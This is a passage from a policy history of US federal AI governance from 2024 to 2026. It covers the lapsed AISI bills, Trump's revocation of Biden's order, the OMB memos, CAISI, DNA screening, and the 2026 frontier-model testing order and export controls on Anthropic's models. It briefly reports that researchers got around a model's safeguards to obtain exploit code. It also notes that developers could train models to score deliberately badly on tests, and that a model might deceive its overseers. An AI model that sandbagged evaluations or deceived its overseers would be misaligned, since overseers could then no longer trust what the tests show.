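The committee approved the AISI bill by voice vote, which usually means that members see little need for a recorded vote. Two more Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, had signed on as sponsors. On the same day, the committee voted 19–7 for the CREATE AI Act, which would have written into law the order's program to give researchers computing time. It also approved a bill on auditing AI systems.

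Cruz tried to replace the AISI bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order and anything similar, but no other senator supported him. He won several smaller amendments, including one that would have required the president to bar federal agencies from issuing rules or guidance saying, for example, that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". The committee thus accepted much of his complaint about civil-rights content, but he still opposed the bill. According to MeriTalk, he said it would write into law a "radical" institute run by White House officials and big technology companies.

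Both AISI bills would have protected the staff who tested models and wrote guidance, but companies would have remained free to refuse the tests, and neither bill would have written the order's compulsory reports into statute. This helps explain why the bills had so much industry support. More than 45 organizations endorsed the Senate bill in July, and a larger group wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 21 October.

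ITI and ARI (2024) organized the October letter, which asked Congress to authorize AISI before the end of the year. ITI is a trade association for technology companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigns for AI safeguards. More than 60 organizations signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, Lockheed Martin, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the Federation of American Scientists. TechNet, an industry group that had attacked the order as a threat to innovation, also signed. The letter argued mainly that other countries were building their own institutes, and that the United States could either lead them or let them "write the rules for this powerful technology".

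### Why nothing passed

After the November election, supporters had about two months before a new Congress took over. Their best chance was to attach the AISI provisions to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Members of both parties were optimistic, Republicans most of all, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*.

Schumer told the Senate on 10 December that the effort had failed. He said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had agreed that their committees should try to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" after the election (Congressional Record, 2024). He thanked Young and another Republican, Mike Rounds, and blamed a handful of their colleagues.

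Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party, but Axios (2024) gave a similar account two days later. Several bills had broad support, and lawmakers had hoped to include them in legislation that had to pass, but a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, prevented this. Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, considered the bills an extension of Biden's regulatory approach. Party leaders and senior committee members must agree to add unrelated provisions to a defense bill at the end of a session, so a small group can keep a provision out even if most members would vote for it. Republicans also had little reason to compromise in December when they would control the White House and both chambers in January.

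The Democrats had missed earlier opportunities. They held the Senate majority throughout 2024, and Schumer controlled its schedule. But the committee did not approve the AISI bill until just before the August recess, and the full Senate never voted on it. The House committee acted in September, less than two months before the election.

On 18 December Congress passed the defense bill without the AISI provisions. The bill contained the first and probably the only AI measures Congress had passed in two years, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). They mostly directed defense agencies to start pilot programs for using AI. The remaining bills lapsed when the new Congress convened on 3 January 2025. Young planned to reintroduce his and said he was "happy to call it something else".

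Thierer was partly right about the order's effect on Congress. Cruz's main argument against the AISI bill relied on the link with Biden, even though AISI was not based on the order. But the bipartisan committee votes all came nine months or more after the signing, so the order cannot have stopped cooperation altogether. AISI, the subject of the bills, also existed because the administration had acted before Congress.

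### Expectations before the inauguration

Many people in Washington thought most of the work would survive even without legislation. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Obama administration official, told Axios on the order's first anniversary that agencies had spent a year writing specifications for government in the age of AI. He said "it won't make sense to throw those specs away and start from scratch", whoever won the election. In December, Axios (2024) wrote that Trump's promise could be "more of a rebrand than a repeal", because agencies had already met more than a hundred deadlines and their work would be hard to reverse.

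AI policy had carried over between administrations before. Trump had signed an order on AI research and standards in 2019, Congress had put much of it into a statute in 2020, and Biden had built on both. Biden's order also repeated themes from Trump's first term, such as trustworthy AI in government. Darrell West of Brookings was less confident of continuity, pointing out that Trump preferred light regulation and that his advisers were already complaining about the rules on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk*.

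Carson's argument was strongest for finished documents. A published guide takes almost no work to keep, and a new administration that withdraws it may have to write another. The argument applies much less to a duty that officials must keep enforcing, since a president can save work by dropping it. Axios identified the reporting requirements and the standards for government purchasing as the two parts of the order that Trump was most likely to overhaul. Carson also assumed that Trump would take into account the effort of redoing the work, although Trump had been promising for a year to get rid of the order.

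### Executive Orders 14148 and 14179

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. His Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order, which is item (ggg) in section 2.

In the opening section, Trump explained the cancellations as a group, criticizing diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" without mentioning AI. His new administration did not respond to The Philadelphia Inquirer's request for comment. The law did not require him to say more. A president can revoke an earlier order with a single line, whereas an agency that repeals a final rule has to explain its decision and normally has to invite comments first.

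Trump also ordered the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council that day to review everything the government had done under the 78 cancelled documents and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. He ordered the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, including the October 2024 memorandum on AI, and recommend within 45 days which to cancel.

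A separate memorandum, the Federal Register's *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025), barred agencies from proposing or issuing any rule or guidance until someone appointed or designated by Trump had approved it. New presidents commonly order such a freeze. Under this one, BIS could not finalize its reporting rule or its cloud rule without that approval. The memorandum did not withdraw either proposal, because it required agencies to withdraw only rules that they had sent to the Federal Register but that had not yet been published there.

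Three days later, on 23 January, Trump signed an order specifically about AI. Executive Order 14179, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave officials three main tasks:

- Trump's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser had to review immediately everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime.
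- OMB had 60 days, until 24 March, to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.
- The same three advisers had 180 days, until 22 July, to write an AI action plan.

Trump did not explain the revocation on 20 January, but the White House gave reasons in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet published with the second order. The White House accused Biden of imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation, and said that AI development must be free from ideological bias. These were the two complaints in the party platform. Trump did not repeat the attorneys general's objection that a president should not make AI policy alone, which would also have applied to his own order.

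The White House has wrongly credited Executive Order 14179 with revoking Biden's order. The fact sheet makes this claim, and Trump repeated it in December 2025, when he recalled ending his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Biden's order had already been revoked on 20 January 2025. The text of Executive Order 14179 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and none of its provisions cancels that order.

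### What ended on 20 January

Revoking an executive order cancels the president's instructions from that day on, but it does not undo what agencies have already done or affect powers that come from a statute. The parts of Biden's order were therefore in different legal positions that evening.

| Part of Biden's AI policy | Position after the revocation | What it would take to change it |
|---|---|---|
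| Instruction to the Commerce Department to require reports from developers and cluster owners | Ended at once | Nothing further |
| Agency tasks not yet due, such as guidance by June 2025 on labeling the government's AI content | No longer required | Nothing further |
| Proposed rules on developers' reports and cloud customers | Never binding, and now frozen | A decision by the Commerce Department to finish or drop them |
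| OMB's memos on using and buying AI | Still binding on agencies | New instructions from OMB |
| NIST's guides for developers | Still available, still voluntary | A decision by NIST to revise or withdraw them |
| AISI and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Still in place | A decision by the secretary of commerce |
| National security memorandum on AI | Still in force, under review | A decision by the president |

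News reports treated the end of compulsory reporting as the main immediate effect of the revocation. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) said the revocation "immediately halts" key safety and transparency requirements for developers. That was legally correct, but the practical change was smaller than it sounds, because BIS had sent only one known survey, a year earlier, and had no final rule requiring companies to keep reporting. The Commerce Department was no longer instructed to request more information, but it kept its statutory power to survey industries and its duty to keep companies' earlier answers confidential.

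Some programs could slow down even though the law had not changed. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer for ARI, Robusto writes that career officials generally respond to a revocation by starting no new work and waiting for the new leadership to approve existing work. He expected the pilot program that gave researchers computing time to continue its existing projects but perhaps take on no new ones. AISI's staff could carry on, but he predicted close scrutiny and a new name for the institute.

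Trump left some of Biden's other AI policies in place. In his last week, Biden had signed two related orders, one on building data centers on federal land and one on cybersecurity. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that neither was among the 78 he revoked. When reporters asked Trump about the data center order the day after the revocation, he did not seem to know it, but he said it sounded like something he would like and that he would not rescind it.

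### Reactions

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place". "Decel" is a dismissive term for someone who wants to slow technology down. Gourley argued that solving most of AI's problems required faster innovation. In *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, Grant welcomed the revocation as the first step toward a policy focused on competition with China.

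Others in the industry were less enthusiastic. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, attended the inaugural festivities and was optimistic about the new administration. But when The Philadelphia Inquirer asked him about Biden's order, he said only that it "had a lot in it" and that his company strongly agreed with some of it. He declined to name any part that had been harmful.

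Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, called the decision a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, another former official in that office, expected companies to feel freer to pause safety measures and to resist working with safety institutes abroad. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the industry had long argued it could adopt many principles of AI governance voluntarily, and that the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment to see if this is true".

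Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, was calmer. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded", she said, because agencies had written their reports and anyone could use them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* also judged that the repeal itself had little substantive effect and gave more weight to the review Trump ordered on 23 January.

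Givens was right about most of the reports, but some of the measures that mattered most for frontier models were unfinished, including AISI's guidelines on misuse and BIS's reporting rule. The revocation on 20 January removed the presidential instruction to complete them.

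## What became of the order's products during 2025

Most of what agencies had created under the order remained in place after Trump revoked it, and his officials spent 2025 deciding what to do with each item. The table includes AISI because the Commerce Department set it up to help carry out the order.

| Product | Outcome | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers and cluster owners | Ended | No new survey or rule |
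| Homeland Security advisory board | Ended | No members since January |
| OMB's memo on using AI | Replaced | M-25-21, issued 3 April |
| OMB's memo on buying AI | Replaced | M-25-22, issued 3 April |
| DNA-screening framework | To be replaced | Successor overdue since August |
| AISI | Kept, with new tasks | Renamed CAISI in June |
| Chief AI officers | Kept | Required by M-25-21 |
| Computing time for researchers | Kept | Still a pilot program |
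| NIST's finished guides | Kept | Still voluntary |
| NIST's guidelines on misuse | Unfinished | Second draft of January 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI | Unclear | No announced decision |

### The reporting duty and the advisory board

The duty to report on models and computing clusters ended, and nothing replaced it. BIS could have sent another survey, but no public record shows that it questioned AI developers again in 2025. The government lost its only compulsory source of information about frontier models.

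The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July, counts the revocation among Trump's achievements because the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This charge is more careful than the one in the January fact sheet, which blamed the order's own requirements. Like the order, the plan cites the Defense Production Act, but it does so for the funding power in Title III, as one way to pay for new manufacturing technology. It also recommends that security agencies work with developers to protect American models from hackers and insiders, though developers can decline.

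The Homeland Security AI advisory board ended on Trump's first day, when Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the AI board's 22 members. He described this as a way to stop wasting resources and did not single out AI. Biden had told the department to create the board under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets a secretary set up advisory committees but does not require this one.

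### OMB's memos, old and new

OMB replaced both of its memos on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. It could rewrite them but could not lawfully leave agencies without guidance, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. As *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) explains, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 also requires OMB to ensure that AI contracts follow that guidance.

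Biden's budget director, Young (2024), told agencies in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* to publish a compliance plan within 180 days and every two years until 2036. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) repeats the instruction in almost the same words, and both memos cite the 2020 statute for it.

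The new memo on use, M-25-21, merges "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact" AI. A system belongs there if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, or critical infrastructure. The two memos make these demands:

| | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
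| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment with independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Measure disparities between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | Assess effects on civil rights and watch for violations of the law |
| Telling people about an adverse AI decision | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | Not a minimum practice |
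| Choice of a human instead of the AI | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Not a minimum practice |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | When appropriate |
| Small pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if the chief AI officer approves |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Under both memos, an agency must stop using a system that cannot meet the minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The grounds for a waiver did not change. Young's memo had already required agencies to publish waivers, although Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) treats public disclosure of them as new.

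Brookings found the continuity between the memos more striking than the change, while the White House said in the AI Action Plan that it had reduced "onerous rules". Brookings is right about the administrative requirements. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, governance boards and annual lists of AI uses, and they still had to test a risky system before relying on it.

The people affected by a decision lost more. Under Biden's memo, an agency that used AI to help decide who receives a benefit generally had to tell rejected applicants that AI had contributed to the refusal and how to contest it. Trump's memo still provides for an appeal but no longer requires the notice, and applicants who don't know that software was involved have little reason to question its output. Biden's memo also required an agency using facial recognition to check whether the system made more mistakes with some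 groups than with others. An agency can now probably comply without measuring this, as long as it considers civil rights in its assessment and looks out for unlawful discrimination. According to Brookings, OMB also removed two items from the list of uses presumed to be risky, one on election infrastructure and one on copying a person's likeness without consent.

Agencies also got more time. Biden's minimum practices had been due for only four months when OMB replaced them and gave agencies another year.

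The purchasing memo, M-25-22, changed less. It applies to contracts that agencies advertise from the end of September 2025, and tells them to work out early whether a product is likely to have high-impact uses. Contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on the government's non-public data without explicit consent. Agencies should also buy American AI where they can and avoid depending on a single supplier. When the White House (2025) announced the two memos, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the government's slow adoption of AI.

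Biden's order, rather than a statute, had created the post of chief AI officer, so OMB could have dropped it. OMB kept the post and put more emphasis on promoting AI. The memo describes the officers as champions of their agency's AI goals, and it lowers the minimum civil-service grade for the job at smaller agencies from GS-15 to GS-14.

### From AISI to CAISI

AISI had no statutory basis either, and shortly after the revocation The Conference Board said it was unclear whether the institute would continue. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

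On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The complaint fits AISI poorly because the institute had no power to regulate companies or censor anyone, and every developer it worked with had volunteered.

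Many of the tasks listed for CAISI resembled the institute's earlier work. It would make voluntary agreements with AI developers, evaluate their models for national security risks, write voluntary guidelines and coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the campaign group ARI, Chris MacKenzie called this a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

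That is a fair description of the testing, though Lutnick narrowed its stated focus to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". AISI had also measured how well Claude and o1 could do software and AI development, which matters if models start to speed up their own improvement. Lutnick's list omits this ability and the danger that a model might deceive its overseers, although the words "such as" left CAISI free to test for both.

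The international role changed more. AISI had hosted the first meeting of a network of safety institutes in November 2024, but CAISI was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It also had to examine American adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors, which are hidden ways to control a model or get into a system. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones.

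### NIST's guides and the national security memorandum

NIST left its voluntary guides to generative AI and secure development in place through 2025. It did not finalize the second draft of its guidelines on misuse of dual-use foundation models that year.

The AI Action Plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide published in January 2023, before Biden's order. Congress had told NIST to write the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of a defense bill, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026). The order led to the framework's companion guide to generative AI, which covers these subjects in much more detail, with separate entries for harmful bias, environmental impacts and the integrity of information.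 The plan does not name the companion guide, so NIST could read the recommendation as covering one document or both.

Trump's review of the October 2024 national security memorandum was due by 6 March 2025, but the White House does not appear to have announced a decision. Lutnick gave CAISI nearly the same role in voluntary testing that the memorandum had given AISI, but without Biden's target for the number of models to test.

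### DNA screening

Government advice on screening orders for synthetic DNA dates from 2010 and was voluntary until Biden's order tied it to research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), gave funding agencies 180 days, until late October 2024, to impose this funding condition. The start was then delayed to 26 April 2025.

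Nine days after that date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which dealt mainly with dangerous research on pathogens. The order also required OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). OSTP had 90 days, until 3 August 2025. Universities that had prepared for the old requirements had to wait for new ones. ASPR's federal website, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that an update was coming.

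The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed stricter screening, with the government enforcing the requirement instead of "relying on voluntary attestation" by suppliers. But in June 2026, more than 400 days after Trump's order, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia still could not tell whether a new framework existed, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026).

The government published the replacement for Biden's framework on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, until October 2027. Suppliers must check sequences of 50 base pairs or more, the same minimum Biden's framework would have reached in October 2026.

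Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST, which has to carry out much of the policy, lacked the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that an attacker could still buy many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Among benchtop machines, the policy covers only new ones, and it still relies on federal funding for enforcement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover privately funded buyers too.

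### What the AI Action Plan took up again

Several of the order's projects returned in the AI Action Plan, usually without credit to Biden. The clearest case is the testing of frontier models for national security risks. The plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it recommends that CAISI evaluate them "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It also argues that because American companies are ahead, the risks in their models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will have later.

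The plan also supports:

- testbeds for trying out AI systems, run by the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation
- the pilot program that gives researchers computing time, which it wants to put on a lasting footing
- open-weight models, which the Commerce Department had declined to restrict in 2024 and the White House now wanted to encourage
- sharing warnings about AI security threats among owners of critical infrastructure, through a new center led by Homeland Security

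The AI Action Plan goes further than Biden did in a few places. It proposes a research program on how models work internally and how to keep them under control, led by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI's help. It also calls for officials to prepare for AI failures in critical services, whereas Biden's reporting requirement didn't cover accidents after a model's release.

The plan consists of recommendations, most without deadlines, so it had no dated list like the one Stanford's researchers had used to check on Biden's agencies. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on frontier models but wrote that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did. None of the plan's recommendations would require an American developer to test a model or report on one.

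### Why some products survived

Statutes protected the order's products most when they required the work. OMB had to issue guidance on agencies' AI, so Trump's officials rewrote the memos, which they might otherwise have cancelled. But the statutes left OMB wide discretion over the contents, and the officials dropped the notice to affected people and the checks for disparities. Statutes that only permitted an activity did not protect it. Section 705 still allowed BIS to question AI developers, and section 871 still allowed Homeland Security to have an AI advisory board, but neither section required them to.

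Having staff inside an established agency also helped the order's products survive. CAISI had employees, agreements with two leading developers and a place within NIST, which dates from 1901. The advisory board had outside members whom an acting secretary could dismiss with one memo. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because BIS's AI reporting stopped even though BIS is a permanent agency with long experience of industrial surveys.

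Usefulness to the new administration explains more of the cases, including the chief AI officers and the researchers' computing time, neither of which was required by its own statute. But it is easy to call anything useful once someone has kept it. A fairer test is to compare each product with the aims Trump announced in January 2025, which were American dominance in AI, lighter burdens on companies and freedom from "ideological bias". Those aims are consistent with keeping model testing and dropping compulsory reports and bias checks.

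DNA screening fits this pattern less well. It served national security, placed no burden on AI companies and had the White House's explicit support. But the old framework stopped working while OSTP wrote a new one, and researchers went fifteen months past Trump's deadline without a settled rule.

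## The return of federal frontier-model testing in 2026

For more than a year after the revocation, the Trump administration left frontier-model testing to CAISI and developers willing to cooperate with it. The White House took up the subject again in April 2026 because of one new model's hacking ability. By December, Trump had signed an executive order on testing and a voluntary safety accord with six companies, and his Commerce Department had used export law to restrict two models.

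### Claude Mythos Preview and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Attackers could use the same skill, so it matters who gets it first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

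Officials soon began working on a policy. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, that it had spent ten weeks helping the government develop the approach in Trump's order, which puts the start in late April. The two sides were otherwise on bad terms. Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier that year because the company would not let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

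Trump planned to sign the order in the Oval Office on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead". The draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine a model before release. Industry representatives had argued that a 90-day period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June, without a ceremony.

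### Executive Order 14409

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with defending computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defenses of military and civilian networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had the same deadline to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

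Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks. NIST, which had led the testing work under Biden, was one of several bodies they had to consult.

They first had to develop a classified set of benchmarks for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold above which a model would become a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models exceed it, after consulting other officials. The order does not define the term further and gives no figure for training compute.

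The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and security rules. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defenses.

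The order places the 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public gets it. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still be within the framework. The order does not require a developer to wait for the results or act on them.

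Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause does not limit agencies' existing statutory powers, which another section of the order expressly preserves. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a license requirement on two models.

On 5 June Trump also signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is mainly about the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he told defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA must also work with companies to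 secure data centers and advanced AI technology, and this work could include joint testing. The memorandum offers developers optional help with protecting their model weights, whereas Biden's order had asked how they protected them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general customers and has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. Government testers helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

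At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). According to Bove, Politico reported that officials had also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

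The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. If so, the bypass added little to what an attacker could already do. AISI's draft guidelines had recommended this marginal-risk test to developers, though here the developer was applying it to its own product.

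Lutnick's letter came from BIS, which had also sent the 2024 survey to AI developers. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that a particular kind of export now needs a license. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis doubtful. The regulation BIS cited covers military-intelligence uses by parties from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. BIS also cited the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

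Even if the models were a controlled technology, the government had to show that letting someone use them was an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. BIS itself had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

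The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a release, even though skilled engineers can reconstruct something like its source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the possibility of copying a model through its answers should not count as a release either. The company Legion Legaltech made similar arguments in a lawsuit it filed on 23 June.

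BIS withdrew the controls before any ruling. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the remaining restrictions. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

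In late June, OpenAI agreed to a government request without needing a letter and gave its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved customers. It launched the model on 9 July.

The episode went much further than anything in Biden's order. In 2023, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers had feared a "permission based approval process". The events of June 2026 were closer to that than the order was. Lutnick wrote that month that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The R Street Institute, which had criticized Biden for acting without Congress, also objected to Lutnick's action. It argued that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods through checkpoints, which software doesn't have.

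Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026), but would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies, without rules that applied to everyone. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

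### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document, describe how the government would measure models or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) counted the 1 August deadline as met. The text may not have been final, though. The day after the announcement, companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI went to Washington to review what *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the current draft.

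Trump had ordered a classified benchmarking process, and there is a reasonable case for keeping it secret. A public test of hacking ability could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to score well on it, or deliberately badly. These reasons do not apply to the framework, which the order does not describe as classified. Developers need to know how to apply, how the government will protect their models and what happens after a worrying result, and publishing those details would not help anyone attack a computer.

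Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Developers of open models had mostly been left out of the preview, although they may need the guidance most because they cannot recall a published model. A framework that only large companies have read partly supports Senator Ted Cruz's 2024 complaint that such companies welcome rules that keep out competitors.

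As of 10 September, the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no published criteria for trusted partners. Those criteria matter commercially because a trusted partner gets a powerful model before its competitors do.

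The federation mainly objected that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards, because they have cleared staff and take no money from AI developers. It also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

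Little about the testing has been published, and nothing comparable to AISI's reports of late 2024, so outsiders can judge it only from the companies' announcements. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and found them extraordinarily strong. The government has therefore tested several leading models, but before the framework existed.

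### The two orders compared

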